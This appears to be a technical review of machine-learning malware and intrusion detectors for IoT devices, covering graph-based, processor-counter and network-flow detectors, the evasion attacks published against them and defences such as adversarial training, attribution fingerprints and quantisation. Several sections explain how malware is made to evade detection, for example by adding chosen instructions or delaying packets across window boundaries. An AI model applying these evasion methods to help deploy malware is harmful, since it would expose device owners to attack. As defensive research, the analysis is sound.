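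Attacks published in 2024 evaded graph-based detectors at reported rates of up to 100%. One study reported a transfer rate of 95.15%, and in another the modified files were on average only 8.35% larger than the originals. These figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that any single attack achieves all three, but they suggest that graphs offer no reliable protection. High transfer would let an attacker prepare malware on a surrogate model, and a file that grew by 8% would be much harder to notice than one several times its original size.

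Soteria is a defence for IoT malware detectors that use control-flow graphs. It follows random paths through the graph and uses short sequences of the blocks along them as features. An autoencoder flags unusual inputs, which may be evasive, and a second neural network classifies the rest. The random paths make the exact features harder for an attacker to predict, but an adaptive attacker could average over many paths and design malware that looks normal to both networks.

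### Which scanners could run on a device

Simple microcontrollers have no files to scan, and Nagy and colleagues intend SIMBIoTA-ML for devices with megabytes of memory. The smallest realistic target device is a Linux router or camera in Bormann's class 10, with 4 to 16 MiB of program storage.

SIMBIoTA and SIMBIoTA-ML would both fit easily on such a device. PATRIoTA's ARM list would also fit, taking between 2% and 9% of the device's storage, but the number of comparisons may make scans too slow. Sándor and colleagues propose running PATRIoTA on a gateway that checks programs before they reach smaller devices. The gateway can scan only files it can read, so malware that arrives over an encrypted connection could pass unscanned. They leave tests of scan speed on real gateways to future work.

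Graph-based detectors need more processing before the model starts. The device has to separate code from data, translate the code into instructions and find the possible jumps. For a program with 5,000 blocks and 8,000 jumps, the graph would need only about 100 KB at eight bytes per block and per jump, but calculating the distances between all pairs of blocks would take roughly 5,000 × 13,000 = 65 million steps. A router could probably do this in seconds, and a few simple counts would take much less time. Soteria also runs two neural networks. It is more practical to run it on a powerful gateway or a server, but a device that sends its files there needs a connection and must wait for an answer before it runs a new program.

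## Malware detectors that monitor the processor

A hardware malware detector classifies a running program from low-level processor activity. Packing a malicious file can make it look new to a scanner that compares files, but the program inside still has to run, so the detector can observe it. In an early study, *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection*, Demme, Maycock and colleagues (2013) examined a few variants of each malware family on Android devices with ARM processors and Linux machines with Intel processors, and could then detect many other variants.

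### How the detector reaches a verdict

The detectors that Khasawneh and colleagues copied divide a running program into windows of about 10,000 instructions and compute a feature vector for each window. The instruction-based version uses the instructions whose frequencies differ most between malware and ordinary programs. The memory-based version counts how many address distances fall into each of several ranges, and the event-based version counts events such as taken branches. A small model, either logistic regression or a neural network with one hidden layer, labels each window as malicious or benign.

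One window is too little evidence for an alarm. A processor that executes 100 million instructions per second completes 10,000 windows a second, so a detector that misjudged 1% of benign windows would raise 100 false alarms a second. Khasawneh and colleagues propose averaging the decisions over several windows. Averaging helps less when the errors repeat. A video encoder, for example, may spend minutes in the same loop, and if one window of that loop looks malicious, the next probably will too.

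The model needs little computation. Logistic regression with 20 features takes 20 multiplications and 20 additions for each window of 10,000 instructions, which is well under 1% of the instruction count. Collecting the features in software would be the slow part. Khasawneh and colleagues cite a typical tenfold slowdown for software that tracks how data moves through a program. Counting in hardware avoids most of this slowdown.

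The counts can come from a circuit added to the processor or from the performance counters it already has. An added circuit can inspect every instruction, but a device maker that buys its processors can't add one. Performance counters are available on many chips that run Linux, but they cover only the events the chip maker chose. Software usually reads them at fixed intervals, often every 10 milliseconds. A processor running 100 million instructions per second executes a million instructions between those readings, or 100 of the windows above.

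Processors have few counters because each one takes up space on the chip. *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes AMD and Intel processors that offer 130 and 196 events, respectively, but can count only six and four at a time. A detector could switch the counters between events while the program runs, but it would then have to estimate the counts it missed.

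Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*, measured the effect of this limit on Linux programs. The table shows the accuracy of four of their 18 classifiers.

| Classifier | 16 counters | 8 counters | 4 counters | 2 counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.3% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 89.2% |
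| Decision tree | 96.6% | 96.1% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Neural network | 82.3% | 82.0% | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| Logistic regression | 79.4% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 70.8% |

They recommend at least four counters. The random forest loses less than three percentage points when the number of counters drops from 16 to four, but more than six when it drops from four to two. Logistic regression does poorly even with 16 counters, and they conclude that linear models are unsuitable for this data.

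### Hiding malware by adding instructions

Tang and colleagues expected processor-level features to be harder for an attacker to control than features of the operating system or the application. Khasawneh and colleagues used the surrogate models described earlier to test this. They had no source code for the malware, most of which was obfuscated, so they used a tracing tool to add instructions while it ran. The added instructions changed the frequencies the detector measured but not what the malware did.

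Adding instructions helped the malware evade detection only when they were chosen with the surrogate rather than at random. Adding one such instruction to each basic block (a stretch of code that runs from start to finish without a jump) hid most of the malware from a logistic regression detector. This increased code size and running time by about 10% each.

Negative weights explain the difference. When a linear detector uses instruction frequencies, a window's score is the average weight of the instructions in it, and instructions that are more common in benign programs tend to have negative weights. If the malware's own instructions have an average weight of s, and added instructions with weight w make up a share p of the window, the new score is

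(1 − p)·s + p·w.

Suppose s is 1 and the detector raises an alarm when the score is above 0. Adding one instruction for every ten original ones makes p 1/11. If the added instruction has a weight of −12, the score falls to (10 − 12)/11, about −0.18, and the malware evades detection. If the added instructions are random and their weights average 0, the score is still about 0.91. These weights are invented, but they show how adding 10% more instructions can be enough when the attacker knows which instruction to add.

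This detector's features are proportions, which added instructions can lower, so removing its negative weights would not give it the guarantee of a monotonic detector.

Since a neural network has no fixed weight for each instruction, Khasawneh and colleagues estimated each instruction's overall influence from the network's internal weights and used these estimates as the weights of a linear model. This approximation worked slightly less well, but malware with two added instructions per basic block still evaded the network about 80% of the time.

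In a variant of the attack that mixed several instructions with negative weights, malware designed using an imperfect surrogate of the linear detector evaded the detector almost as often as malware designed using the detector itself.

All these experiments targeted detectors that use instruction frequencies. Attackers can also manipulate memory patterns directly, but events such as cache hits are harder to control because they depend partly on the rest of the system. The 10% slowdown also matters only if the attacker cares about speed. Khasawneh and colleagues acknowledge that malware would be undetectable if it ran one of its own instructions among thousands of normal ones, but they argue that this is too slow for malware that sends spam or generates fake advertising clicks. The delay may matter less for router malware that spends most of its time waiting for commands.

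In *Adversarial Attack on Microarchitectural Events based Malware Detectors* (2019), Pudukotai Dinakarrao, Amberkar and colleagues ran harmless code beside unmodified malware to produce extra cache misses and mispredicted branches. They used a surrogate neural network to work out how many were needed. To lower a count, they inserted delays, because a slower program causes fewer events in each 10-millisecond reading. The resulting counts differed from the planned ones by less than 3% on average.

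The attack reduced the detector's accuracy from 82.76% to 18.04% and the share of malware it detected from 83% to 18%. Accuracy fell below that of random guessing because the attack also made benign programs look malicious. These false alarms could help the attacker if they lead the owner to switch the detector off. The same attack transferred to a logistic-regression detector and cut its accuracy to 5.1%.

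### Retraining after an attack

A manufacturer that obtains samples of the evasive malware can use them for adversarial training. Khasawneh and colleagues tried this first with logistic regression. As they increased evasive samples to 25% of the training malware, the detector caught more evasive malware without flagging more benign programs, but it missed more ordinary malware.

A linear detector separates malware from benign programs with a single straight boundary. Evasive malware falls on the benign side, and if the boundary moves to catch it, the detector may no longer separate ordinary malware from benign programs. The neural network could curve its boundary around both ordinary and evasive malware. It learned to detect the evasive samples even when they were a small part of the training set, and it was no less accurate on ordinary malware or benign programs.

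The attacker can copy the retrained network too. Khasawneh and colleagues repeatedly added evasive malware to the training set, retrained the network, and attacked it again. Each retrained network detected the malware designed to evade the previous one but missed new malware designed to evade it. After seven generations, training failed because the network could no longer separate malware from benign programs.

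They offer two explanations. The instruction frequencies of malware and benign programs may not differ enough after an attacker has modified the malware for several rounds, or the network may have been too small to represent such a complicated boundary. If the network was too small, a larger one might last longer, but it would need more memory and computation. The malware also became slower with each generation, so an attacker might have given up before the seventh.

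On deployed devices, the cycle of evasion and retraining favours the attacker. The manufacturer must find samples of the new malware, then retrain the model and update every device, while the attacker needs only one updated device to start the next round. Retraining is worthwhile against malware that is already spreading, but it doesn't remove the weakness that the attacker exploited. This is why Khasawneh and colleagues turned to detectors that switch at random between several models.

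In *HMD-Hardener*, Dhavlle, Shukla and colleagues report a much better result for adversarial training. Their attack is apparently the one by Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers. The attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 18.1%, and training on attacked samples brought it back to 81.2%.

The figure of 81.2% is best read as accuracy against an attack that the defender has already seen. It doesn't show that the detector can withstand an adaptive attacker, who would train a new surrogate on the hardened detector and work out new counts to imitate. The paper's abstract mentions no second attack of this kind. Khasawneh and colleagues' neural network also looked secure after its first retraining, when they tested it only on the malware it had learned from, but their next attack succeeded.

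### Whether processor counts are evidence of malware

These detectors rely on malware leaving a recognisable trace in the processor's activity. Zhou and colleagues dispute that it does, in a paper subtitled "Myth or Fact?". The processor does similar work when ransomware encrypts a victim's files as when an ordinary program encrypts files to keep them private, and its counters don't record who holds the key. Zhou and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for finding correlations in small datasets without explaining why the chosen events should indicate malice.

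In one study, researchers ran 962 malicious and 962 benign Windows programs on real machines, 32 times each, and recorded six types of processor event for a minute per run. The best classifier, a random forest, had an F1 score of 84.84%. When they repeated the training and testing 1,000 times with different divisions of the data, the random forest's score fell to 81.29% and a neural network's fell from 78.75% to 35.66%. More than 20% of the alarms were false, although half of the programs were malicious. The researchers estimated that such a detector would wrongly flag 264 programs in a standard Windows 7 installation.

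They also built ransomware into the text editor Notepad++. None of their classifiers detected the combination, even after training on the editor and the ransomware separately.

Zhou and colleagues criticised, among other things, how earlier researchers tested detectors. Several studies recorded each program many times and put some recordings in the training set and others in the test set. The detector then only had to recognise programs it had already seen, which a list of file hashes could do. Other studies measured programs in virtual machines. When Zhou and colleagues ran two standard programs both inside and outside a virtual machine, no processor event gave identical counts in the two settings, and for most events the counts were only weakly correlated.

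They include earlier work by Khasawneh's group in this criticism because it used virtual machines and Pin, a tool that traces each instruction in software. The group used the same set-up for the evasion experiments above. However, Pin counts instructions itself, so errors in virtual performance counters don't affect the group's instruction frequencies, though the recordings still lack the noise of real counters.

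Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues reply that the F1 scores mostly support detection with counters, and that the paper doesn't explain in detail how to make malware with benign-looking counts. In *When Machine Learning Meets Hardware Cybersecurity*, He, Miari and colleagues make a similar point and add that the result depends heavily on the choice of classifier. They tested detectors that used four events on malware that was not in the training data. Standard classifiers did badly, but a boosted random forest, which combines several forests and focuses on earlier mistakes, caught 95% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 2%.

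This reply has some merit. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign programs, a detector that called everything malware would have an F1 score of 67%, so a score of 81% shows that the counters carry information. That score is still too low for a detector that acts alone. Even the 2% false-positive rate of He and colleagues would produce 20 false alarms a day on a device that checks 1,000 benign programs daily. Zhou's group has since described its work in milder terms. In *A Cautionary Tale* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the group presents the same F1 scores as a warning about methods and writes that many later researchers have avoided the faults it identified.

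Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues side with the supporters in their 2026 paper, which first appeared at a conference in 2024. Their detector reached 98.3% accuracy using 16 events, but most processors can't count that many in one run, so the 95.6% it reached with four is more relevant. The test used 3,700 malicious and 3,700 benign samples, but the paper doesn't specify whether samples from the same program could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, the objection about recognising familiar programs applies here too. The researchers didn't test any attacks and left that to future work.

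### Errors in the counters

The counters can also give wrong or misleading numbers. In *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, Das, Werner and colleagues reviewed 41 security papers that used the counters. Only four acknowledged that counts can vary between identical runs, and none corrected for it.

Das and colleagues ran small test programs on three generations of Intel processor and compared the processors' event counts with the correct totals. In one loop with a million branches, the counter recorded 1,000,247. The excess matched the number of page faults, which occur when a program uses memory the system has not yet made available to it. An error of 0.02% would hardly matter, but they warn that an attacker can increase it by deliberately causing page faults. They consider variations of 1% to 5% enough to make some detectors perform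 poorly.

A larger discrepancy came from an instruction that repeats itself. Pin counted a million repetitions as a million instructions, while the hardware counter recorded 253, probably because it counted all the repetitions as one instruction. Both ways of counting are defensible, but a detector trained on Pin's counts could fail on a device that uses the hardware counter.

Another error comes from programs sharing a processor. The counters record all activity on a core, whichever program causes it, so the operating system must save and restore the counts each time it switches programs, or one program's activity will end up in another's record. Das and colleagues found that some well-known detectors didn't do this. The mistake made little difference in a test on attacks only a few dozen instructions long, where a detector that tracked the switches raised 79 correct alarms and one that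 didn't raised 77. It matters more for malware classification, which relies on much longer recordings.

A designer can avoid some of these problems by tracking program switches, choosing events that give stable counts, and training the detector on the type of processor the product will use. These measures don't help with the Notepad++ problem, where the counts may be accurate but combine malicious and benign activity.

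### Measurements on embedded hardware

Most of this evidence comes from desktop and server computers. Khasawneh and colleagues traced Windows 7 programs in a virtual machine, and Zhou and colleagues also used Windows 7. The groups led by Pudukotai Dinakarrao and He both ran Linux programs on Intel Xeon server processors. Embedded devices often have ARM or MIPS processors, which use different instructions and may count different events.

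A linear model trained on ARM instructions should have the same basic weakness, because it would normally have negative weights too. Adding one instruction per basic block could slow the malware by more or less than 10%, since blocks can have different lengths on another processor. A small device also has less spare processor time, which might make the slowdown easier to notice.

In *Side-Channel Assisted Malware Classifier with Gradient Descent Correction for Embedded Platforms*, Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2018) tested a detector on an embedded board with a dual-core ARM Cortex-A9 processor running Linux. They argue that embedded devices suit this kind of detector because such devices run a limited set of programs. The detector can then look for departures from a known set of benign programs, which is easier than telling malware from every program a desktop user might install.

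This detector measures an unknown program indirectly. While the program runs, the device repeatedly runs five ordinary Linux commands, such as those that list files and active programs. The detector counts six kinds of event during each command, giving 30 combinations of command and event. A statistical test compares the counts for each combination with those recorded while known benign programs ran. The detector then calculates a weighted sum of the differences, which should be near 0 for benign programs and near 1 for malware.

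The team used 162 malware samples for ARM and 50 benign benchmark programs. They trained the detector on 192 of these and tested it on the other 20. With its initial weights, the detector missed one of the ten malicious test programs. After further training, it classified all 20 correctly, but with only ten malicious programs in the test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. The team also reports error rates of 0.19% for benign programs and 0.01% for malware over repeated random selections, but these tests reused the same small collection.

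The detector used about 9 MB of virtual memory and 16.8% of processor time. A Linux router with 64 MB could probably spare the memory, but a sixth of its processor time is a lot for constant monitoring. Detection may also be slow, because five commands must each run 50 times while the unknown program is active. Malware could do damage during those 250 runs, before the detector identifies it.

Alam and colleagues did not test evasion. They suggest that malware writers would find it difficult to change low-level event patterns while keeping the malware working, but the two attacks above did this on larger processors. Their detector may have a similar weakness. All its initial weights were positive, but the adjustment that improved its accuracy made half of them negative. Malware could lower its own score by causing unusual counts in the combinations with negative weights.

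## Intrusion detectors that read network traffic

Malware that hides its processor activity still has to use the network to receive commands, attack other machines or send out stolen data. A network intrusion detector looks for these actions in the traffic. It can run on the device or on a gateway, where malware on an infected device can't switch it off. However, the malware controls the timing and size of its packets, and many detectors rely on these values.

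### How packets become features

Most of these detectors classify flows. A flow is a series of packets that share the same two addresses, the same two ports and the same protocol. For each packet, the software does the following:

1. It reads the header and finds the flow's entry in a table, or creates one.
2. It adds one to the packet count and the packet's length to the byte count, separately for each direction.
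3. It calculates the time since the previous packet and updates the totals for these gaps.
4. When the connection closes or goes quiet, it calculates the duration, rates and averages and passes them to the model.

If an attacker sends 20 packets of 60 bytes each in 0.2 seconds, the flow has a packet count of 20, a byte count of 1,200, an average packet size of 60 bytes and a rate of 100 packets per second. These features don't depend on the packets' contents, so they also work on encrypted traffic, as *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (2021) points out.

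Many routers can already export flow records, but usually with only a few fields. *Tanchun* (2026), a detector for floods of web requests, therefore uses only start times, packet counts, byte counts and durations.

Other detectors divide time into fixed-length windows and compute features from the packets in each window. This lets them make decisions at regular intervals even when a connection stays open for hours, but the features depend on where the window boundaries fall.

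### Which features the attacker controls

| Feature | Who controls it | Limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Packets and bytes sent, and the gaps between packets | Attacker | The attack must still do its work |
| Source port | Usually the attacker | Some networks rewrite or restrict ports |
| Destination port | Victim, if the attack targets a particular service | A Telnet attack must use the port where Telnet is listening |
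| Packets and bytes in the replies | Victim | The attacker can provoke replies but not set their size |
| Flags and header sizes | Mostly the protocol | A TCP connection must open in a fixed way |
| Totals, rates and averages | Whoever controls the values behind them | They change together with those values |

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort 13 common features in a similar way. The attacker can directly change three: the duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. Another five are totals and rates that depend on these three and on the replies. They treat the remaining five as fixed: reply packets, reply bytes, protocol and both ports. Treating the source port as fixed is cautious, since a program can usually choose its own.

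The three features the attacker can change are nearly the same as the fields in exported flow records. A gateway detector that uses only those records therefore has little information outside the attacker's control, apart from the replies. When malware contacts its own command server, the attacker controls the replies too.

### What it costs to change the traffic

An attacker can wait longer between packets, pad them or send extra ones. These changes hinder some attacks more than others. If the flow above lasts 1.2 seconds instead of 0.2, its rate drops from 100 to 17 packets per second, and the attacker needs six such flows at once to send as much traffic as before. Padding each packet from 60 to 120 bytes keeps the packet rate but doubles the bandwidth needed. Delays, like added instructions, matter less to malware that only waits for commands.

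In *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, Novo and Morla (2020) measured how well traffic between malware and its command server could evade a neural network detector with 86 features. Their attack holds back the packets that close a connection, which makes the connection appear to last longer without changing the malware.

| Change to the malicious flows | Share the detector missed |
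|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| All features, changed freely | 95.0% |
| Duration only, longer or shorter | 58.8% |
| Duration only, longer | 35.5% |
| Duration only, longer, made in recorded packets | 26.1% |
| Duration multiplied by 5 | 57.9% |
| Duration multiplied by 20 | 78.6% |
| Duration multiplied by 100 | 91.9% |

Each realistic restriction made the calculated attack less successful. Changing the recorded packets worked less well than changing the feature alone, probably because the delay also altered other timing features. But multiplying the duration by 20 worked better and required no calculation. The disadvantage for the attacker is that malware that repeatedly opens and closes connections may contact its server less often.

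An attacker may be able to evade detection without changing the software on the infected device. When Novo and Morla allowed increases in a wider set of features, changes on the server's side alone evaded detection 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for changes on the malware's side. The malware in these tests dates from 2016 to 2019. The detector has more than 2.8 million parameters, far too many for most microcontrollers, and a smaller one could do better or worse.

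Detectors that use time windows can be attacked with less effort, by delaying packets. Suppose a detector counts packets in ten-second windows, and malware sends ten packets in the last half-second of one window. Delaying five of them by up to half a second moves them into the next window, so the detector counts five in each. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* tests such an attack on industrial traffic. The attack needs no queries to the detector, no surrogate model and no recordings of benign traffic, and it keeps each delay within the flow's normal timing variation. The attacker must guess the length and start of the windows, though common tools use only a few standard lengths. The attack made detection worse for flows with enough packets to redistribute and had almost no effect on others. A comparison attack that queried the detector many times per window succeeded more often.

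Changes in timing don't defeat every detector. *NetSentry* (2022) slowed attacks by several factors and found no effective impact on its deep-learning detector. Evasion also depends on how abnormal the original traffic was. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020), Han and colleagues' packet-timing attack had an evasion rate above 97% on three of the six traffic sets and above 70% on five. They note that one set, a distributed flood, had an anomaly score many orders of magnitude higher than the others before any changes.

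### An attack prepared on a surrogate

Debicha and colleagues tested an attack by an outsider who never queries the detector. The attacker knows roughly what kind of IoT network the victim has, builds a similar one, records its traffic and trains a surrogate detector on the recordings. The attack relies on traffic that fools the surrogate also fooling the real detector.

The method calculates the average duration, packet count and byte count of benign flows. It then moves a malicious flow towards these averages in up to ten steps. At each step it tries every combination of the three features, and it stops when the surrogate classifies the flow as benign. Preparing one flow took less than two seconds on average for every attack type and model.

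The researchers used two public datasets from test networks at UNSW Canberra, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT. They trained four detectors: nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. XGBoost's detection rate for distributed floods fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. The detection rate for backdoor traffic, which gives an attacker remote access to a machine, fell from over 90% to under 10% for all four detectors.

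These are some of the largest drops. Across all pairings of surrogate and detector, the detectors still caught between 47% and 69% of the modified traffic, so transfer worked about a third to half of the time.

The test also favored the attacker. The researchers split each dataset between the attacker and the defender instead of recording a separate network for the attacker. Both halves contain the same devices and attack tools, so the surrogate probably matched the detector better than one trained on an imitation network would. This matters less for a detector in a product that the attacker can buy.

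Debicha and colleagues call the changes subtle because the average change in duration was at most about 1.2 seconds. But one extra second would cut the rate of the 0.2-second flow above by five-sixths. They don't report how much damage the slower attacks would still do. They also tested altered flow records and don't describe replaying the corresponding packets.

### Traffic that could not exist

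An edited flow record may match no real traffic, like the ten-packet connection in the first section, and packet size limits can reveal this. Take the flow with 20 packets and 1,200 bytes again. Suppose an algorithm finds that the detector's score falls if the packet count rises to 50, and it leaves the byte count unchanged. That makes 24 bytes per packet. The headers of an ordinary TCP packet alone take at least 40 bytes, and most networks limit a packet to 1,500, so if the byte count B includes headers, a flow with n packets must satisfy

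40n ≤ B ≤ 1,500n.

With 50 packets, the total must be between 2,000 and 75,000 bytes, so 1,200 is impossible. The attacker can make the flow valid by sending 50 packets of 60 bytes each, for a total of 3,000. The rate then rises to 250 packets per second unless the flow also lasts longer, and the higher rate may reveal the attack.

A check for impossible records is useful to researchers but doesn't protect a device. The device computes its features from packets it has received, so it will never produce such a record.

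*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how common invalid examples are. The researchers applied seven standard attack algorithms to a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an old public dataset of network connections, and used a filter to find invalid results. With the worst algorithm, 80.3% of the examples were invalid. Some belonged to two protocols at once or combined a protocol with a service that doesn't use it. The published filter doesn't compare numerical features as in the example above, so it may have accepted some impossible traffic.

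The table shows the effect of filtering on three attacks generated with one neural network and tested on other classifiers. Severity is the study's measure of how much an attack harms a classifier. JSMA changes a few selected features, C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and PGD adjusts all the features in repeated steps.

| Classifier | JSMA, before → after | C&W, before → after | PGD, before → after |
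|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 37.0 → 23.3 | 32.8 → 23.3 | 38.0 → 2.4 |
| Random forest | 41.6 → 4.3 | 39.2 → 31.4 | 48.0 → 4.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.4 → 44.1 | 35.3 → 25.8 | 38.4 → 0.9 |
| Convolutional neural network | 23.8 → 10.0 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 54.4 → 0.2 |

Filtering removes nearly all the threat from projected gradient descent (PGD), which tends to change features that must stay fixed. Attacks that make a few small changes remain serious, especially against the decision trees and forests that suit small devices. Attackers can also blend a malicious flow with a real flow from the class it should imitate. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review, describes one such method, FlowMerge, which produced realistic flows and succeeded every time.

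### Detectors that rely on port numbers

A detector can also score well in tests by learning about the test network rather than about attacks. If every attack in a dataset uses the same port, a model can find the attacks by looking only at the port. It will score well because the test data comes from the same network and attack scripts. Engelen and colleagues found that the destination port alone was enough for high accuracy on a widely used dataset.

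*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* tests whether coarser port information prevents this. The researchers trained a decision tree and three small neural networks, each between 4.7 and 7.9 KB, on the Edge-IIoTset dataset. They replaced exact port numbers with four categories: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and above 49151. The other features were the protocol and four TCP flags.

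To find out which features mattered, they used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one input x among its M features:

f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M.

Here φ₀ is the model's average output, and every other φ is the amount that one feature adds or subtracts. In the two models examined, the decision tree and one of the networks, the five most important features were all port categories, which accounted for 83% of the total importance in the tree and 73% in the network.

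The tree's most important feature was the absence of a destination port. The port was missing from 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but from only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT, two other industrial and IoT datasets. All four models had an F1 score of 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset. Without retraining, and with realistic shares of benign traffic, they scored 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT.

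Those scores are very poor. Attacks make up 10.6% of the Gotham data and 7.3% of the WUSTL-IIoT data, so a detector that raised an alarm for everything would score 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL-IIoT. The tree came close to doing that on WUSTL-IIoT. It caught 97.6% of attacks, but its accuracy of 7.8% implies that it also flagged about 99% of benign traffic. On Gotham, the models missed between 39% and 55% of attacks. Missing data may explain part of the failure on WUSTL-IIoT, because that dataset has no TCP flags and zeros were used in their place.

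Detectors that rely on ports can be easy to evade. If a model's main sign of an attack is a missing destination port, an attacker flooding a victim with pings, which have no ports, could switch to UDP packets and use just as much of the victim's bandwidth. This is an inference from the feature weights, since the study didn't test attacks that change ports.

Its separate robustness test used HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the detector's predicted labels. The attack cut the accuracy of the decision tree and one neural network from about 95% to about 50%, and that of the other two neural networks to 6%. These two also did best on Gotham, so a good result on traffic from a new network is no evidence of robustness. The test used 100 samples and one run. The paper does not describe any check that the altered records could come from real traffic, where every feature is a yes-or-no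 value and a value of 0.3 would be meaningless.

Leaving out ports, as the ESP32 team did, removes this shortcut and saves memory, but the model may learn another. Retraining on data from the new network helps some models. The tree's score on Gotham rose from 0.17 to 0.64 after the researchers added 14,805 labelled examples to its training data, but one of the neural networks never improved. The owner of a home camera can't collect that many examples, though a factory might be able to.

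### Attribution fingerprints

SHAP can also serve as a defence. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, use the list of SHAP values for an input as a fingerprint of how the model reached its answer. An evasive input may have ordinary feature values but an unusual fingerprint. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the fingerprints of unmodified traffic. If z is a new fingerprint and A(z) is its reconstruction, the system flags the input when

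‖z − A(z)‖² > 0.02.

The detector was tested on CIC-IoT2023, a dataset from 105 IoT devices, with 10,000 unmodified inputs and 10,000 evasive ones for each of three attacks. It caught between 99.0% and 100% of the evasive inputs and wrongly flagged 0.45% of the unmodified ones. An autoencoder with adversarial training caught between 66% and 92% of the evasive inputs and wrongly flagged 2.65% of the unmodified ones.

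The gain is likely to be smaller on real traffic. The test used three attacks, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and nothing constrained their outputs to be valid traffic. In Grini and colleagues' study, all three became nearly harmless after filtering. The attacker was not adaptive, because it knew the intrusion detector but not the fingerprint check. According to the paper's formulas, the fingerprints come only from malicious traffic. If so, the 0.45% doesn't show how often the system would flag benign traffic. The published SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, which looks like an error because the two attacks work differently.

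Sharma and colleagues recommend the method for devices with few resources, but they ran it on a Tesla V100, a data-centre processor, and report no running times. Their version of SHAP compares each input with a set of stored background examples. As a rough estimate, 100 examples of 39 four-byte features would take up about 16 KB, and each decision would take at least 100 times as long as running the detector alone. A detector that needs 1 millisecond would need at least 100 milliseconds, before the autoencoder runs. A gateway could do this for a few suspicious flows, but a microcontroller could not do it for every flow.

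### DYNAMITE: choosing among nine defences

Adversarial training takes far less computation on the device than fingerprints do. But when Novo and Morla repeatedly retrained their detector on evasive traffic, eventually no version was best against every attack. *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by keeping nine defences and training an XGBoost model to choose one for each input.

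DYNAMITE was tested with six attacks on WUSTL-IIoT and UNSW-NB15, the dataset used for LiteShield. The table gives average F1 scores. The last row shows the result of always picking the best defence for each attack, which requires knowing in advance which defence that is.

| | UNSW-NB15 | WUSTL-IIoT |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single defence | 69.6% | 58.5% |
| DYNAMITE | 77.5% | 66.7% |
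| Best possible choice | 79.2% | 75.2% |

DYNAMITE scores about eight percentage points higher than the best single defence on both datasets. The 65.8% improvement given in the paper's summary is the average relative gain on WUSTL-IIoT, and most of it comes from one attack, DeepFool, where the score rose from 5.6% to 25.4%. For the other five attacks, the average is 8.5%, and on one of them DYNAMITE scored slightly lower than the single defence.

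The selector was also trained on all six attacks, at a different strength, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a new kind of attack. As with the fingerprints, the attacks changed feature values with no check that the result was still valid traffic. Chen and colleagues report no scores on unmodified traffic, which is most of what a deployed selector would handle.

Choosing a defence takes DYNAMITE 0.67 to 0.84 milliseconds per input on a server with an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The paper presents this as a 96.2% saving, but that is compared with running all nine defences on every input, which nobody would do on a small device. Storage is probably the bigger problem. Most of the defences are separately trained versions of the detector, so nine copies of the 26 KB network on the ESP32 would take 234 KB, plus space for the selector. That would fill almost all the flash storage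 of the Arduino board described earlier. A Linux gateway has enough room, but even there an attacker can copy DYNAMITE as a single detector, because it is deterministic.

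## What low-precision arithmetic does to robustness

Neural networks on microcontrollers usually store their weights and intermediate results as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This conversion, called quantisation, cuts weight storage to a quarter and suits chips that lack floating-point hardware. It also changes how a network responds to small changes in its input, which can make some attacks fail.

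### How rounding treats a small change

The usual rule converts a number x into an integer q:

q = round(x/s) + z.

The network treats the integer q as the value s(q − z), where the step s is the gap between neighbouring values and z is the integer that stands for zero. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so a step of 0.05 covers a range of about 12.8. Numbers outside the range get the nearest end value.

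With s = 0.05 and z = 0, an input of 1.00 becomes 20. If an attacker adds 0.02, the result is 1.02/0.05 = 20.4, which also rounds to 20, so the network receives the same input as before. If the attacker adds 0.03, the result is 20.6, which rounds to 21, so the network receives 1.05, a full step of 0.05 above the original input. Rounding can therefore erase a small change or enlarge it, depending on how close the input is to the next step.

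Rounding has the same effect on the same input every time, unlike random hardware noise. The detector therefore stays deterministic, and an attacker with a copy can work out in advance which changes to an input will survive rounding.

### Why rounding can hide the way to an evasive input

Many attacks follow the slope of the detector's score, changing each feature in the direction that lowers the score. An attacker who can see scores but not the model can estimate the slope by trying two nearby inputs:

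slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h.

Suppose the score f is the input rounded with the same step of 0.05. Without rounding, the slope would be 1 everywhere. At x = 1.00 with h = 0.01, both trial inputs round to 1.00, so the estimate is 0 and the attack has no direction to follow. At x = 1.025 with h = 0.001, one trial input rounds to 1.00 and the other to 1.05, so the estimate is 0.05/0.002 = 25, which is far too steep.

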